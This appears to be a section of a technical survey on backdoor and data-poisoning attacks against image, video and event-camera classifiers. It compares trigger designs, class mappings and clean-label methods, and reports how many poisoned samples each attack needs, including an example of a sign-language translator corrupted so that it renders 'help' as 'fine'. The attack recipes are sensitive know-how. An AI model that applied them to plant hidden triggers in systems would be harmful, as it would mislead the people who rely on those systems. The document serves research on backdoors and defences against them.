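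A trigger that works only on chosen classes is most useful when people other than the attacker may carry it. If a face-recognition system identifies everyone in a certain type of glasses as the administrator, an employee who buys a similar pair could expose the backdoor. Tang and colleagues describe an attack that avoids this, in which the system identifies a corrupt administrator wearing the trigger as the chief executive but still recognises anyone else who wears it. An attacker who wanted to give several accomplices the same access would need a many-to-one attack. A selective trigger can also evade defences that look for a pattern with the same effect on every class.

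When only the attacker can add the trigger, leakage to other classes often doesn't hurt the attack. A particular white square would also make the model classify birds as trucks, but nobody else is likely to put that square on a photograph. The attacker can get a narrow effect from an all-to-one backdoor by putting the trigger only on the images they want misclassified.

The same applies to the sign-language attack that Li and colleagues consider. If the attacker can edit the trigger into the clips of a few chosen words, an all-to-one backdoor changes those words and leaves the rest of the message intact. The attacker needs a trigger that works on some signs and not on others only if the signer wears the trigger throughout, because an all-to-one backdoor would then translate every sign as the same word.

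## Attacks that cannot both add the trigger and change the label

In the comparisons so far, the attacker could put the trigger on a picture of a cat and also label that picture "truck". Some attackers can do only one of these. If a dataset's owner checks the labels, an attacker who contributes images has to mount a clean-label attack. An attacker who is paid to label images can choose the labels but cannot change the pixels.

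A clean-label attacker usually poisons only the target class, so the size of that class limits how many images they can poison, however many source classes there are. An all-to-one attack therefore has no more images to poison than a one-to-one attack. In two experiments with restricted attackers, the all-to-one attack was also less successful than the one-to-one attack.

### Imitating triggered images

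In the attack from *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, the trigger never appears in the training data. The attacker takes an image t of the target class and an image s of the source class with the trigger pasted on it, then searches for a new image z:

minimise ‖f(z) − f(s)‖², with no pixel of z more than 16 brightness levels (out of 255) from t

f stands for the features that a pretrained network computes. The image z looks like the target class to a person and is correctly labeled, but its features resemble those of a triggered source image, so a classifier trained on these features learns to assign triggered source images to the target class. To make the attack work on new photographs, the attacker creates many poisoned images together. In each round, the attacker draws a new sample of triggered source images, pairs each poisoned image with a similar image from the sample, and moves the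 poisoned image's features closer to those of its partner.

The main comparison used 20 ImageNet classes, and the victim trained only the last layer of the network. With one source class, the attack succeeded on 69.3% of triggered images from that class, averaged over ten source-target pairs. With every class as a source, it succeeded on 30.7% of triggered images from the 19 classes other than the target. Each rate covers only the classes the attack was meant to affect, so leakage cannot explain the gap.

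The paper gives 5% as the chance level for the second figure, but a trained classifier should assign images to the target by mistake much less often than that. This one recognised 88.5% of clean images, so if its errors fell evenly on the wrong classes, it would assign only about 0.6% of images to the target by mistake. The all-to-one backdoor therefore worked, though weakly.

The two attacks probably used the same number of poisoned images, 400. The paper gives that number for the 20-class experiments, but the one-source attack reused images from a two-class experiment, in which the attacker made 400 and normally used the best 100. The results fit 400 better, since the two-class attack succeeded 56.3% of the time with 100 poisoned images and 78.6% with 400. If the one-source attack used only 100, it did better than the other attack with a quarter as many images.

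### Changing only the labels

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* introduces an attack called FLIP, which leaves every training image untouched and changes some of the labels. It has three steps:

1. The attacker trains a model on an ordinarily poisoned copy of the data, for instance with triggered trucks labeled "deer", and saves the model's parameters at intervals.
2. The attacker searches for labels that make clean images change the parameters in the same way. Starting from saved parameters θ, one training step on a batch with triggered images leads to θ₁. One step on the clean versions of those images, with the attacker's labels, leads to φ₁. The search minimises ‖θ₁ − φ₁‖² / ‖θ₁ − θ‖².
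3. The search gives each image a score for every class. The attacker changes the labels of the images on which a wrong class beats the true class by the most.

The table shows the results for a ResNet-32 network on CIFAR-10, with "deer" as the target and a faint wave across the whole image as the trigger. The one-to-one attack uses trucks as its source class.

| Labels changed | One source class | All nine source classes | Lead of the one-to-one attack (points) |
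|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 12.4% | 17.2% | −4.8 |
| 300 | 54.9% | 28.0% | 26.9 |
| 500 | 87.2% | 58.1% | 29.1 |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 88.9% | 10.5 |
| 1,500 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 4.2 |

The first column of results comes from triggered trucks alone, and the second from triggered images of any class except deer. As in the hidden-trigger experiment, each attack was tested only on its own source classes.

The all-to-one attack needed roughly twice as many changed labels as the one-to-one attack for a similar result. It reached 58.1% with 500 changed labels and 88.9% with 1,000, while the one-to-one attack reached 54.9% with 300 and 87.2% with 500. Going from one source class to nine therefore increased the number of changed labels needed by far less than ninefold.

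The all-to-one attack's lead at 150 labels may not be real. The published margins of error cover variation between training runs, but not between the sets of labels that the search produces. Elsewhere in the paper, the one-to-one attack with the same settings scored 12.0% and 16.2% at 150 labels, and the higher figure is one percentage point below the all-to-one result. The gaps at 300 and 500 labels are too large for this kind of variation to explain.

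Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the one-to-one attack with 1,500 changed labels and tried three pairs of classes other than trucks and deer.

| Source and target | Success on triggered source images |
|---|---|
| Truck to deer | 99.7% |
| Car to truck | 99.4% |
| Dog to cat | 94.7% |
| Cat to dog | 94.4% |

The last two rates are slightly below the 95.6% of the all-to-one attack on deer, even though cats and dogs are easy to confuse. A model trained on correct labels already classified 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats, compared with 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer. So with 1,500 labels, the one-to-one attack does not always have the higher rate. It is unknown whether its advantage at 300 or 500 labels is as large for other pairs.

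The trigger affected success more than the mapping did. With 1,000 changed labels and trucks as the source, FLIP succeeded 99.5% of the time when the trigger was a small patch in each corner, but only 21.2% when it was three altered pixels. Dey and Islam put the patch in a single corner and reached 32.4% with 1,500 labels. The original attack used all four corners because random cropping during training can cut one off.

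A simpler method in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* also appears to work better with one source class, but this result is weak evidence. The method changes the labels of the images that most resemble the trigger pixel by pixel. With 1,000 changed labels, it succeeded 17.9% of the time on trucks and 2.7% across all nine source classes. Those labels are 20% of the 5,000 trucks and 2.2% of the 45,000 images in the nine classes, so both success rates are close to the share of mislabeled images. The model may have learned to classify some trucks as deer whether or not the trigger is present. FLIP's success rate was far above the mislabeled share. With 300 changed labels, at most 6% of the trucks, the model classified 54.9% of triggered trucks as deer.

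### Why more source classes are harder to imitate

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* attributes its result to the variety of the source images. Triggered images from many classes differ so much that a small set of altered target images can hardly represent them all. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* describes the weaker all-to-one result as expected but does not explain why.

The same explanation could plausibly cover both attacks. Varied images help a model learn a trigger that appears on them, but here no training image contains the trigger, so the attacker has to reproduce its effect with other images. That effect depends partly on what the source images show. In the hidden-trigger experiment, 400 poisoned images could all imitate triggered images of one class, or about 21 could imitate each of 19 classes.

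FLIP mostly changes the labels of source-class images, which supports this account, since nothing in the method confines it to that class. Dey and Islam found that 1,297 of the 1,500 labels changed in the attack on trucks belonged to trucks, and that 1,416 of those changed in the attack on dogs belonged to dogs. A clean truck labeled "deer" is a natural substitute for a triggered truck labeled "deer" because the two differ only in the trigger. If an attacker needed substitutes from nine classes, 1,500 changed labels would provide about 167 for each. The all-to-one attack probably did better than these numbers suggest because part of what the model learns from one class carries over to the others.

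Another possible cause of the hidden-trigger result is that the victim trained only the last layer, so the network could not develop a new feature that detects the trigger on any background. Such a network might also have trouble learning an ordinary all-to-one backdoor. The paper compared its attack with ordinary poisoning only for two classes and one source, where the two methods performed about equally well. With 400 poisoned images, ordinary poisoning succeeded 77.7% of the time and the hidden trigger 78.6%. Frozen layers cannot explain the FLIP result, however, because the victim in that experiment trained the whole network.

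### Putting the trigger on the target class

The order need not reverse when a clean-label attacker can show the trigger during training. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *NARCISSUS*, designed an all-to-one attack for someone who has images of the target class but none of the victim's other classes. They argue that earlier clean-label attacks needed many poisoned images because their triggers had nothing to do with the target. Their attack computes a trigger that strengthens the target's own features:

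trigger = the faint pattern δ that minimises the sum, over target images x, of loss(prediction for x + δ, target label)

The predictions come from a substitute model, which the attacker trains on public images of other things and then briefly on the target class. The attacker then adds the computed pattern to a few target-class images without changing their labels.

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of the training set | Success on all other classes |
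|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0.05% | 97.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50 | 0.05% | 85.8% |
| PubFig (faces of 83 people) | 3 | 0.024% | 99.9% |

The trigger in this attack is itself a strong sign of the target class, so the attack doesn't have to imitate any source class. Adding the trigger should push a bird, a cat or a ship in the same direction. In the toy model from earlier, the trigger already raises the target's logit a little before any poisoning, and training only has to increase the effect. Limiting the attack to one source class would take extra work.

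Zeng and colleagues also tested two clean-label attacks that they classify as one-to-one, the hidden-trigger attack and Sleeper Agent. Sleeper Agent alters target images so that they have the same effect on training as triggered source images. On CIFAR-10, the two attacks succeeded on only 4.9% and 6.0% of images from their source class. The comparison shows the value of a well-chosen trigger, but it is weak evidence about the mapping, because the attacks differ in both trigger and mapping. The hidden-trigger attack is also not strictly limited to one source class, since it had a 30.7% success rate with 19 classes.

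The success of Narcissus also depends on more than the poisoning rate. Zeng and colleagues made the trigger three times as strong at test time as in training. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues (2025) reran the attack on CIFAR-10 with 25 randomly chosen images, and it succeeded only 56.2% of the time. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 20 images and a weaker trigger, which they did not strengthen at test time, and Narcissus succeeded 0.5% of the time.

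### How many images clean-label attacks need

If the target class is "truck" and an attacker adds the trigger to a correctly labeled truck image, the model can learn the label from the wheels and ignore the trigger. In a cat image relabeled "truck", only the trigger predicts that label. Nguyen and colleagues give this as the reason that clean-label attacks, which leave labels unchanged, need more samples.

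They therefore poison target images that are hard to recognise as the target. Their method computes features with a pretrained network and selects the target images with the highest average distance to their 50 nearest neighbours in the class. The attacker needs no images from other classes and no knowledge of the victim's network. The table shows their results for a small patch on CIFAR-10.

| Poisoned images | Share of the target class | Success with random images | Success with unusual images |
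|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5% | 30.8% | 90.0% |
| 500 | 10% | 45.0% | 92.1% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 78.3% | 99.3% |

The same selection raised Narcissus's success rate from 56.2% to 89.7% with 25 images, while choosing the most typical images lowered it to 13.1%. Yang, Chen and colleagues found the opposite for attacks that change labels, where unusual images worked worse than random ones. The difference makes sense because a model can learn that the trigger matters from a typical cat labeled "truck", but not from a typical truck with the same label.

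Selection doesn't help every attack this much. When Nguyen and colleagues poisoned 20% of the target class with the patch on traffic signs, selection raised success only from 6.1% to 21.3%. Poisoning even most of the class can fail. *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of two attacks whose triggers vary from image to image. Both attacks succeeded at most 2.2% of the time, with 80% of the target class, or 400 images, poisoned. The paper attributes this to competition from the target's own features and to the difficulty of learning a trigger that keeps changing.

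Yang, Huang and colleagues approached the problem from the other direction and looked for a fixed pattern that stands out as much as possible from natural images. In most photographs, neighbouring pixels have similar brightness. The attack therefore uses the pattern g, with values between −1 and 1, that maximises

λ × sum over neighbouring pixels of (gᵢ − gⱼ)² + β × sum over all pixels of gᵢ²

where λ and β are positive constants. Both sums are largest when every pixel has full strength and the opposite sign from its neighbours, which gives a checkerboard with squares one pixel wide. The attacker can work this out without any data or a substitute model. The result agrees with the earlier calculation for a linear classifier, in which a trigger that overlaps little with the clean data needs few poisoned samples.

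The checkerboard was tested as an all-to-one attack and scored on every class except the target. These success rates are for a trigger that was no stronger at test time than in training.

| Dataset | Images in the target class | Poisoned images | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 20 | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 50 | 96.4% |
| CelebA-8 (faces) | 46,088 | 20 | 100% |
| IN-100 (100 ImageNet classes) | 1,300 | 520 | 83.8% |

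On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 74.4% of the time with a single poisoned image. Success also depended on the network. On a small vision transformer, the attack succeeded only 35.8% of the time with 20 images and 53.6% with 100.

In most of these datasets, the target class has far more images than the attack needs, but IN-100 is an exception. The attack there used 40% of the target class and a stronger trigger than on the other datasets. Reducing the number of poisoned images from 520 to 460 cut success from 83.8% to 59.2%. An attacker limited to 20% of the class could poison only 260 images, and adding source classes would not raise that limit because all the poisoned images come from the target class.

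## What changes in video classifiers

Video datasets often have small classes, so an attack on one class can poison only a few clips. In UCF-101, 20% of one action is about 19 training clips. But a clip contains dozens of frames, and an attacker can put the trigger on all of them. If a network learns more from a poisoned clip than from a poisoned photograph, 19 clips might be enough. Li and colleagues made their argument about video, so both effects matter to it, but they tested only all-to-one attacks.

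### How a video classifier reads a clip

Most video classifiers sample a fixed number of frames from a recording, often 32, and predict one label for the resulting clip. A clip of 32 colour frames, each 224 by 224 pixels, contains about 4.8 million numbers, compared with 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image.

Networks combine the frames in several ways:

- A CNN+LSTM applies an image network to each frame and passes the results, in order, to a second network that keeps a running memory.
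- A 3D convolutional network slides small filters across height, width and time together, so a filter can respond to movement. I3D and SlowFast are of this type. R(2+1)D and S3D save computation by splitting each filter into a spatial part and a temporal part.
- A transformer such as TimeSformer learns how much weight to give each frame when interpreting the others.
- A two-stream network analyses the pixels and the optical flow separately, then combines the two predictions. Optical flow is an estimate of how each part of the picture moves between frames.

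A poisoned clip has one label and adds one term to the training loss, no matter how many of its frames carry the trigger. Its frames also usually show the same person against the same background. Poisoning one clip with 32 triggered frames is therefore not equivalent to poisoning 32 photographs, though the extra frames may make the trigger easier to detect.

### A trigger spread through the whole clip

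Li and colleagues built a trigger that changes over time. The attacker uses a Fourier transform to express a clip as a sum of waves that vary across the picture and from frame to frame. The attacker then strengthens some of these waves by a fixed amount, converts the result back into video and limits the pixels to valid values. Every pixel changes slightly, and no single frame contains the whole trigger.

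In the main experiments, Li and colleagues poisoned 20% of each class and trained four 3D convolutional networks for ten epochs. For Greek Sign Language, they used 50 randomly chosen signs. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Dataset | SlowFast | R(2+1)D | S3D | I3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | 97.9% | 99.4% | 96.9% | 97.3% |
| HMDB-51 | 97.6% | 99.6% | 90.4% | 85.0% |
| Greek Sign Language | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% |

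The attack also succeeded 97.8% of the time on a TimeSformer given only eight frames per clip. Clean accuracy usually fell by less than five percentage points, but for R(2+1)D on UCF-101 it fell from 77.4% to 69.9%.

The two lowest success rates are both on HMDB-51, but a shortage of clips doesn't explain them. When Li and colleagues kept the same two networks and poisoning rate but built the trigger with two other transforms, the attack succeeded on 96.8% to 99.4% of clips.

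The Fourier trigger, which changes over time, did not work better than simpler triggers at this poisoning rate. With SlowFast on UCF-101, it succeeded 97.9% of the time, compared with 98.6% for a white square in every frame and 99.4% for a blended picture. Li and colleagues designed the Fourier trigger mainly to be hard to detect.

Li and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate on UCF-101 from 1% to 40%. At 5%, or about 477 clips, SlowFast and R(2+1)D had success rates above 90%. At 1%, only R(2+1)D had a success rate of around 80%. These figures are rough. In another experiment at 5% with the same number of altered waves, SlowFast and R(2+1)D reached only around 80%. Li and colleagues chose the waves at random, so a different selection may explain the gap.

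### What this suggests about a few dozen clips

At the 1% rate, R(2+1)D was trained on only about one triggered clip per action, so it must have learned a rule that generalized across actions. If a one-to-one attack also needs about 95 triggered clips in total, 19 could be too few even for R(2+1)D, and 95 could be too few for the other three networks.

But a one-to-one attack doesn't need such a rule, and a small number of clips can cover one action fairly well. In UCF-101, clips in the same group tend to share a person and a setting. An average action has 94 training clips in 18 groups. If the attacker picks 19 of those clips at random, they will come from about 13 groups, and deliberate selection can cover all 18.

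The failures at 1% also depend on the training schedule and the trigger, so they don't establish a minimum poisoning rate for video. Training for ten epochs with 95 poisoned clips presents a triggered clip to the network 950 times. Hammoud and colleagues poisoned 10% of UCF-101 and trained for 40 epochs, which gives about 38,000 presentations. The three networks that hardly learned the backdoor might have learned it better with more training or a stronger trigger. With 5% of the data poisoned, S3D learned the backdoor once Li and colleagues altered 7,225 waves at each chosen time frequency instead of 625.

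### Whether extra frames help

A simple calculation shows why 32 triggered frames may be worth much less than they seem. Suppose a network measures how strongly each frame resembles the trigger. The trigger adds a fixed amount to this measurement, but the frame's ordinary content also affects it. Let σ² be the variance that the content causes and ρ the correlation between the content of any two frames in a clip. If the network averages its measurements over n frames, the variance from the content is

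σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

Frames from the same clip are much alike. With ρ = 0.9, averaging 32 of them reduces the typical error by a factor of only 1.05, compared with 5.7 if the frames were unrelated (ρ = 0).

A trigger that changes between frames can avoid this problem. Suppose it raises the measurement in half the frames and lowers it by the same amount in the rest. The network can then subtract one group of frames from the other, which cancels whatever the frames have in common. The remaining variance is σ² × (1 − ρ) / n, and the typical error is about 18 times smaller than with one frame. In this model, varying the trigger helps far more than repeating it, provided the network learns to do the subtraction.

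Hammoud and colleagues took five triggers from research on images and tested two versions of each on I3D, one identical in all frames and one that changed from frame to frame. The changing version of the white patch, for example, moved between frames. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the success rate with identical triggers and the second is the rate with changing ones. Kinetics-Sounds is a set of videos of actions that a listener could recognise from the sound.

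| Trigger | UCF-101 | HMDB-51 | Kinetics-Sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.6% / 100.0% | 98.9% / 99.5% | 99.1% / 99.7% |
| Blended image | 99.3% / 99.4% | 86.7% / 96.0% | 97.5% / 95.8% |
| Wave pattern | 100.0% / 100.0% | 99.8% / 100.0% | 99.9% / 100.0% |
| Warping | 99.8% / 99.8% | 99.6% / 99.8% | 99.1% / 99.6% |
| Altered frequencies | 99.3% / 99.3% | 97.5% / 98.7% | 97.9% / 95.3% |

The changing trigger did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons before rounding, but usually by less than a point. With 10% of the data poisoned, most attacks already worked almost every time, so there was little room for improvement. The largest gain was for the blended trigger on HMDB-51, where the changing version used random noise in place of a picture. That gain may have come from the noise rather than the change over time.

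The number of triggered frames mattered much more. In the supplement to the same paper, Hammoud and colleagues put the trigger on 1, 8 or 16 of the 32 frames, using the same number in training and testing. The table shows the results for identical triggers on UCF-101, with the earlier results for all 32 frames in the last column.

| Trigger | 1 frame | 8 frames | 16 frames | 32 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
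| Patch | 92.6% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Blended image | 65.2% | 96.3% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Wave pattern | 95.3% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Warping | 69.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% | 99.8% |
| Altered frequencies | 3.5% | 3.8% | 95.0% | 99.3% |

Changing the trigger over time mattered most where the identical trigger failed. With altered frequencies on eight frames, the identical version succeeded 3.8% of the time and the changing version 96.3%. Variation can therefore make a weak trigger learnable, as the calculation suggests. On Kinetics-Sounds, however, it reduced the success rate of the blended trigger on a single frame from 49.1% to 4.7%.

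The extra triggered frames may have helped the network learn the trigger, or only helped it detect the trigger afterwards. The table cannot distinguish between the two. To do so, Hammoud and colleagues trained networks with different numbers of triggered frames and tested each network with 1, 8, 16 and 32 triggered frames. Training with a single triggered frame gave the best results overall. They conclude that the number of triggered frames matters mostly at test time.

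This is evidence against the idea that a poisoned clip has more effect on training because it repeats the trigger many times. A network that has learned to react to one triggered frame probably reacts even more reliably to 32 triggered frames. However, these networks trained on about 950 poisoned clips. With only 19 poisoned clips, a trigger on one frame might be too weak for the network to learn, and repeating it might matter more.

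### How sampling can remove part of a trigger

A video system may discard the frames that carry the trigger. If it samples 32 evenly spaced frames from a 160-frame video, a trigger on one randomly chosen frame has a 20% chance of reaching the network. Many systems also crop the frames, which can cut off a trigger patch in the corner.

Frame sampling can also drop the trigger during training, which makes a shortage of poisoned clips worse. If an attacker puts a one-frame trigger on 19 videos and the system samples 32 of 160 frames, the trigger remains after sampling in about four of them per epoch. The network learns nothing about the trigger from the other 15, which are mislabeled videos. Li and colleagues and Hammoud and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiments by adding the trigger after sampling.

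At test time, many systems classify several clips from the same video and average the results. In the earlier toy model, a clean cat had a logit of 4 for "cat" and 0 for "truck", and a selective trigger raised "truck" by 3 and lowered "cat" by 3. If a share r of the clips contains the trigger and the system averages the logits, the attack succeeds when

3r > 4 − 3r, or r > 2/3

An all-to-one trigger that raises "truck" by 6 and leaves "cat" unchanged has the same limit, because 6r > 4 also requires r > 2/3. Averaging by itself therefore doesn't favor either mapping. But an attacker who doesn't care about leakage can let training strengthen the trigger further, so that it works when fewer clips contain it.

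Frame sampling does less to weaken a trigger that lasts for the whole video. Li and colleagues added their trigger to 32 frames and then kept only 16. The attack still succeeded on 96.4% of UCF-101 clips with S3D, compared with 96.9% when the attacker knew how the system would sample.

The trigger also doesn't have to match the training trigger exactly. Li and colleagues left the trained networks unchanged and altered different time frequencies in the test clips. Lower frequencies than those in training still activated the backdoor in all four networks. At higher frequencies, success declined quickly for SlowFast but much less for R(2+1)D. They call this effect "collateral damage", a term that *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* uses for a different effect, leakage to other classes.

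Combining the video with a second source of information can also weaken an attack. Hammoud and colleagues paired backdoored video networks with an untouched audio network. When they averaged the two networks' outputs, the attacks succeeded only 63% to 75% of the time. When they instead trained one classifier on both networks' features, with the trigger still only in the video, the attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time. The joint classifier could learn to rely on the triggered video, whereas averaging gave the audio a fixed influence.

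### Clean-label attacks on small video classes

In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020) found that an existing image attack almost always failed on UCF-101. The attack distorts images of the target class so that their normal features are less useful, then adds a fixed patch without changing the labels. They poisoned 30% of the target class in each of five datasets. VOC2012-10 contains ten classes from a larger collection of photographs, and UCF-10 contains ten classes from UCF-101. The numbers of poisoned examples below are estimates based on the class sizes.

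| Dataset | Classes | Poisoned examples | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1,500 | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 150 | 43.7% |
| VOC2012-10 | 10 | about 120 | 25.2% |
| UCF-10 | 10 | about 30 | 47.2% |
| UCF-101 | 101 | about 30 | 1.1% |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to four conditions that make an attack harder: video input, high resolution, many classes with few examples each, and labels that the attacker cannot change. The table suggests that video input may matter least. VOC2012-10 and UCF-10 both have ten classes and large pictures, but the attack did better on video with about a quarter as many poisoned examples. This may mean that a poisoned clip has more effect on the classifier than a poisoned photograph, but the evidence is weak because the datasets show different things and Zhao and colleagues used different networks for images and video.

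Classes in UCF-10 and UCF-101 are about the same size, so a shortage of poisoned clips cannot explain the fall from 47.2% on UCF-10 to 1.1% on UCF-101. But UCF-101 has ten times as much other data, and the trigger has to work on 100 source classes instead of nine. The comparison doesn't separate the two effects. If the number of source classes is responsible, a clean-label attack on one source action could be easier than an all-to-one attack, as it was in the hidden-trigger and FLIP experiments on images.

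Zhao and colleagues then designed a stronger attack:

1. The attacker trains a network on clean videos and starts with a random patch in the corner of the frame.
2. The attacker adjusts the patch until it pushes videos from all the other classes towards the target class. The patch can differ from frame to frame.
3. The attacker distorts some videos of the target class to make their normal features less useful, adds the patch and keeps the correct labels.

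This attack succeeded 82.2% of the time on UCF-101 with a 20-by-20-pixel patch and about 30 poisoned clips. Across ten target classes, success ranged from 70.2% to 91.3%. So a few dozen clips can be enough for an all-to-one attack on video, even without changing labels. But the patch pushes videos towards the target before any poisoning, so an attack with an ordinary trigger would probably need more clips.

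In the same setting, a patch with a different random pattern in each frame succeeded at most 2.2% of the time on UCF-101, so changing the trigger over time was not enough by itself. The success rate of the trigger designed to imitate the target class's normal features stayed above 60% when the attacker poisoned between 20% and 70% of that class, but fell to nearly zero at 100%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that with so few clean clips left, the network no longer learned those features.

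Two common features of video systems weakened the attack. Random sampling, cropping and rotation during training lowered its success rate from 82.2% to 56.3%. In a two-stream network with 70% of the target class poisoned, the success rate was 68.5% on the pixel stream, 15.2% on the optical-flow stream and 54.7% on the average of the two. Zhao and colleagues had designed the patch for pixels, and it worked poorly on optical flow, which estimates movement.

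Hammoud and colleagues dispute the conclusion that image attacks work poorly on video, pointing out that Zhao and colleagues tested only visible patches with unchanged labels. The results are compatible because image triggers work very well on video when the attacker can change the labels of 10% of the clips, but often fail when the attacker can poison only 30 clips and must keep their labels.

In *Stealthy 3D Poisoning Attack on Video Recognition Models*, Xie, Yan and Hong (2022) report success rates of up to 95% for another clean-label attack with less than about 0.5% of the data poisoned, which would be 48 clips in the UCF-101 training set. They assume that the victim trains only a simple classifier on features from a fixed network. They also criticise earlier attacks for relying on a "one-to-one mapping", by which they mean matching each poisoned video to one particular source video,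 not misclassifying one class as another.

### Triggers made from timing

Video also allows triggers that add nothing to the picture. Hammoud and colleagues delayed the video by two frames on UCF-101 and three on the other datasets, and this lag triggered the backdoor 97.2% to 98.8% of the time. Researchers have recently studied timing triggers in more detail on event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of full pictures.

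*Temporal Poisoning* (Riaño, Picek and colleagues, 2026) describes a clean-label, all-to-one attack on spiking neural networks trained on such recordings. A spiking neuron accumulates input over time and fires when the total passes a threshold, so its response depends on when the input arrives. The trigger moves all of a recording's events into one of 16 time steps without changing where they occurred.

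One of the datasets, DVS-Gesture, contains recordings of 11 hand and arm gestures. It has only 97 training examples of the target gesture, about as many as a UCF-101 class has. The table gives the average success over three training runs.

| Poisoned recordings | Success |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0% |
| 9 | 16% |
| 19 | 34% |
| 29 | 83% |
| 38 | 77% |
| 48 | 84% |

Success rose steeply between 19 and 29 recordings, which supports the idea that a small class may supply too few samples for a reliable backdoor. But the required number depends on the data. On CIFAR10-DVS, a set of event-camera recordings based on CIFAR-10 images, nine poisoned recordings gave 84% success and 45 gave 100%. Neither result transfers directly to a 3D convolutional network, which has no neurons that accumulate input this way.

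The position of the burst mattered as much as the number of recordings. On DVS-Gesture, the attack succeeded 82% of the time with the burst at the start, 80% at the end and 18% in the middle. A related trigger, which moved the events into several early time steps, weakened as the number of steps grew. Riaño and colleagues suggest that spreading out the events makes the recording look more normal.

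A visible object works better as a trigger when it appears for longer. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacks a world model for driving, which predicts the next four video frames from the previous four. The attack inserts an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the first four frames of some training sequences and leaves the next four unchanged, so the rider seems to vanish. It succeeds if the rider is missing from all four predicted frames.

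| Poisoned share of training sequences | Rider in all four input frames | Rider in only some frames allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.8% | 11.3% |
| 2.5% | 86.2% | 77.6% |
| 5% | 92.5% | 78.4% |

Doubling the share of poisoned data added 6.3 points when the rider used as the trigger was always visible, but only 0.8 points when the test included shorter appearances.

The experiment also shows that one edited recording can supply several poisoned samples. At the 5% rate, Shuai and colleagues obtained 2,613 training sequences from 1,500 edited frames, so some frames must appear in more than one sequence. An attacker with a few long videos of one action could likewise cut them into many overlapping clips, though these would add little variety. The world model outputs pictures, not class labels, so the experiment has no source classes to compare.

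### Attacks on chosen classes

In *T-Backdoor*, Miah, Vu and Bi (2026) tested a many-to-one attack on a spiking network trained on CIFAR10-DVS. Three classes were sources, and the training data included cover samples from the other classes. The trigger was a delay, a change in playback speed or a swap of two frames. They call their ordinary attack "one-to-one" because it has one target, but its triggered samples are not limited to one source class.

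| Trigger | Success on the three source classes | False triggers on other classes | Success of the ordinary attack with 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 83.7% | 28.0% | 75.7% |
| Changed speed | 79.0% | 41.3% | 100.0% |
| Swapped frames | 80.7% | 26.8% | 52.2% |

With 10% of the data poisoned, the ordinary attack succeeded at least 99.9% of the time with each of the three triggers. Miah and colleagues don't give the number of poisoned samples in the many-to-one test, so the gap of 16 to 21 points may reflect a difference in that number as well as a harder rule. The changed speed was the easiest trigger to learn in the ordinary attack and also leaked most, which fits the earlier finding that a strong general link between trigger and target is hard to confine.

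The many-to-one attack leaked more than a comparable attack on CIFAR-10 photographs in *CASSOCK*, where leakage was 13.7%. One likely reason is that the spiking network classified only 71% of clean recordings correctly without a backdoor.

The same problem could affect video classifiers. Without a backdoor, the four networks that Li and colleagues tested correctly classified 77% to 91% of UCF-101 clips but only 54% to 69% of HMDB-51 clips. An attack on HMDB-51 that must work on one action and leave 49 others unaffected would probably do much worse than the all-to-one attack, even with plenty of poisoned clips.

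None of these experiments compares an all-to-one attack on video with a one-to-one or many-to-one attack that uses the same number of poisoned clips, so the idea that video's extra frames narrow the gap between these attacks is still a hypothesis. The comparison of UCF-10 with VOC2012-10 weakly supports it, but the success of training with a single triggered frame counts against it. Extra frames should also help both kinds of attack, and success rates near 100% could hide a difference in how many poisoned clips each needs.

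A direct test would compare 19, 50 and 95 poisoned clips, drawn either from one action or from many, and vary the number of frames that contain the trigger. It would score the source action separately from the other actions.

### The sign-language case

Li and colleagues consider many-to-one attacks more practical for sign-language translation. Their example of the danger is a system that translates "help" as "fine". The attacker needs an effect limited to certain words.

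Poisoning 20% of each source class in the Greek Sign Language dataset gives an attacker about 26 poisoned recordings with one source sign and 132 with five, before any test data are set aside. By the same calculation, the all-to-one attack on 50 signs had about 1,290. Li and colleagues varied the poisoning rate only on UCF-101, so it is unclear how much less successful an attack on sign language would be with 132 or 26 poisoned recordings.

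Sign language suits a selective attack better than general action recognition does in one respect. The networks recognised 94% to 96% of the signs correctly without a backdoor, so recognition errors should weaken the attack only slightly. Cover samples would also be easy to find. An attack on five signs in the full dataset leaves 304 others that the trigger should not affect, and one recording of each would give more than twice as many cover samples as poisoned ones. If the results on traffic signs carry over, a few dozen cover samples would remove most of the leakage. The attacker would need to take the most care with signs that resemble one of the five.

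An attacker who can add the trigger only to the sign for "help" doesn't need a selective backdoor, but the trigger then has to work when it appears only briefly. In Hammoud and colleagues' UCF-101 experiments, four of the five identical triggers succeeded at least 94.9% of the time when they appeared in a quarter of the frames.

A trigger that works in very few frames can also affect neighbouring words. If the system's clip of the next sign includes the last triggered frame of "help", it may translate that sign as "fine" too. On UCF-101, the patch trigger succeeded 92.6% of the time with only one triggered frame in both training and testing. An attacker who wants to change a single word would do better with a trigger that needs several frames to work.

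## When the model is checked for backdoors

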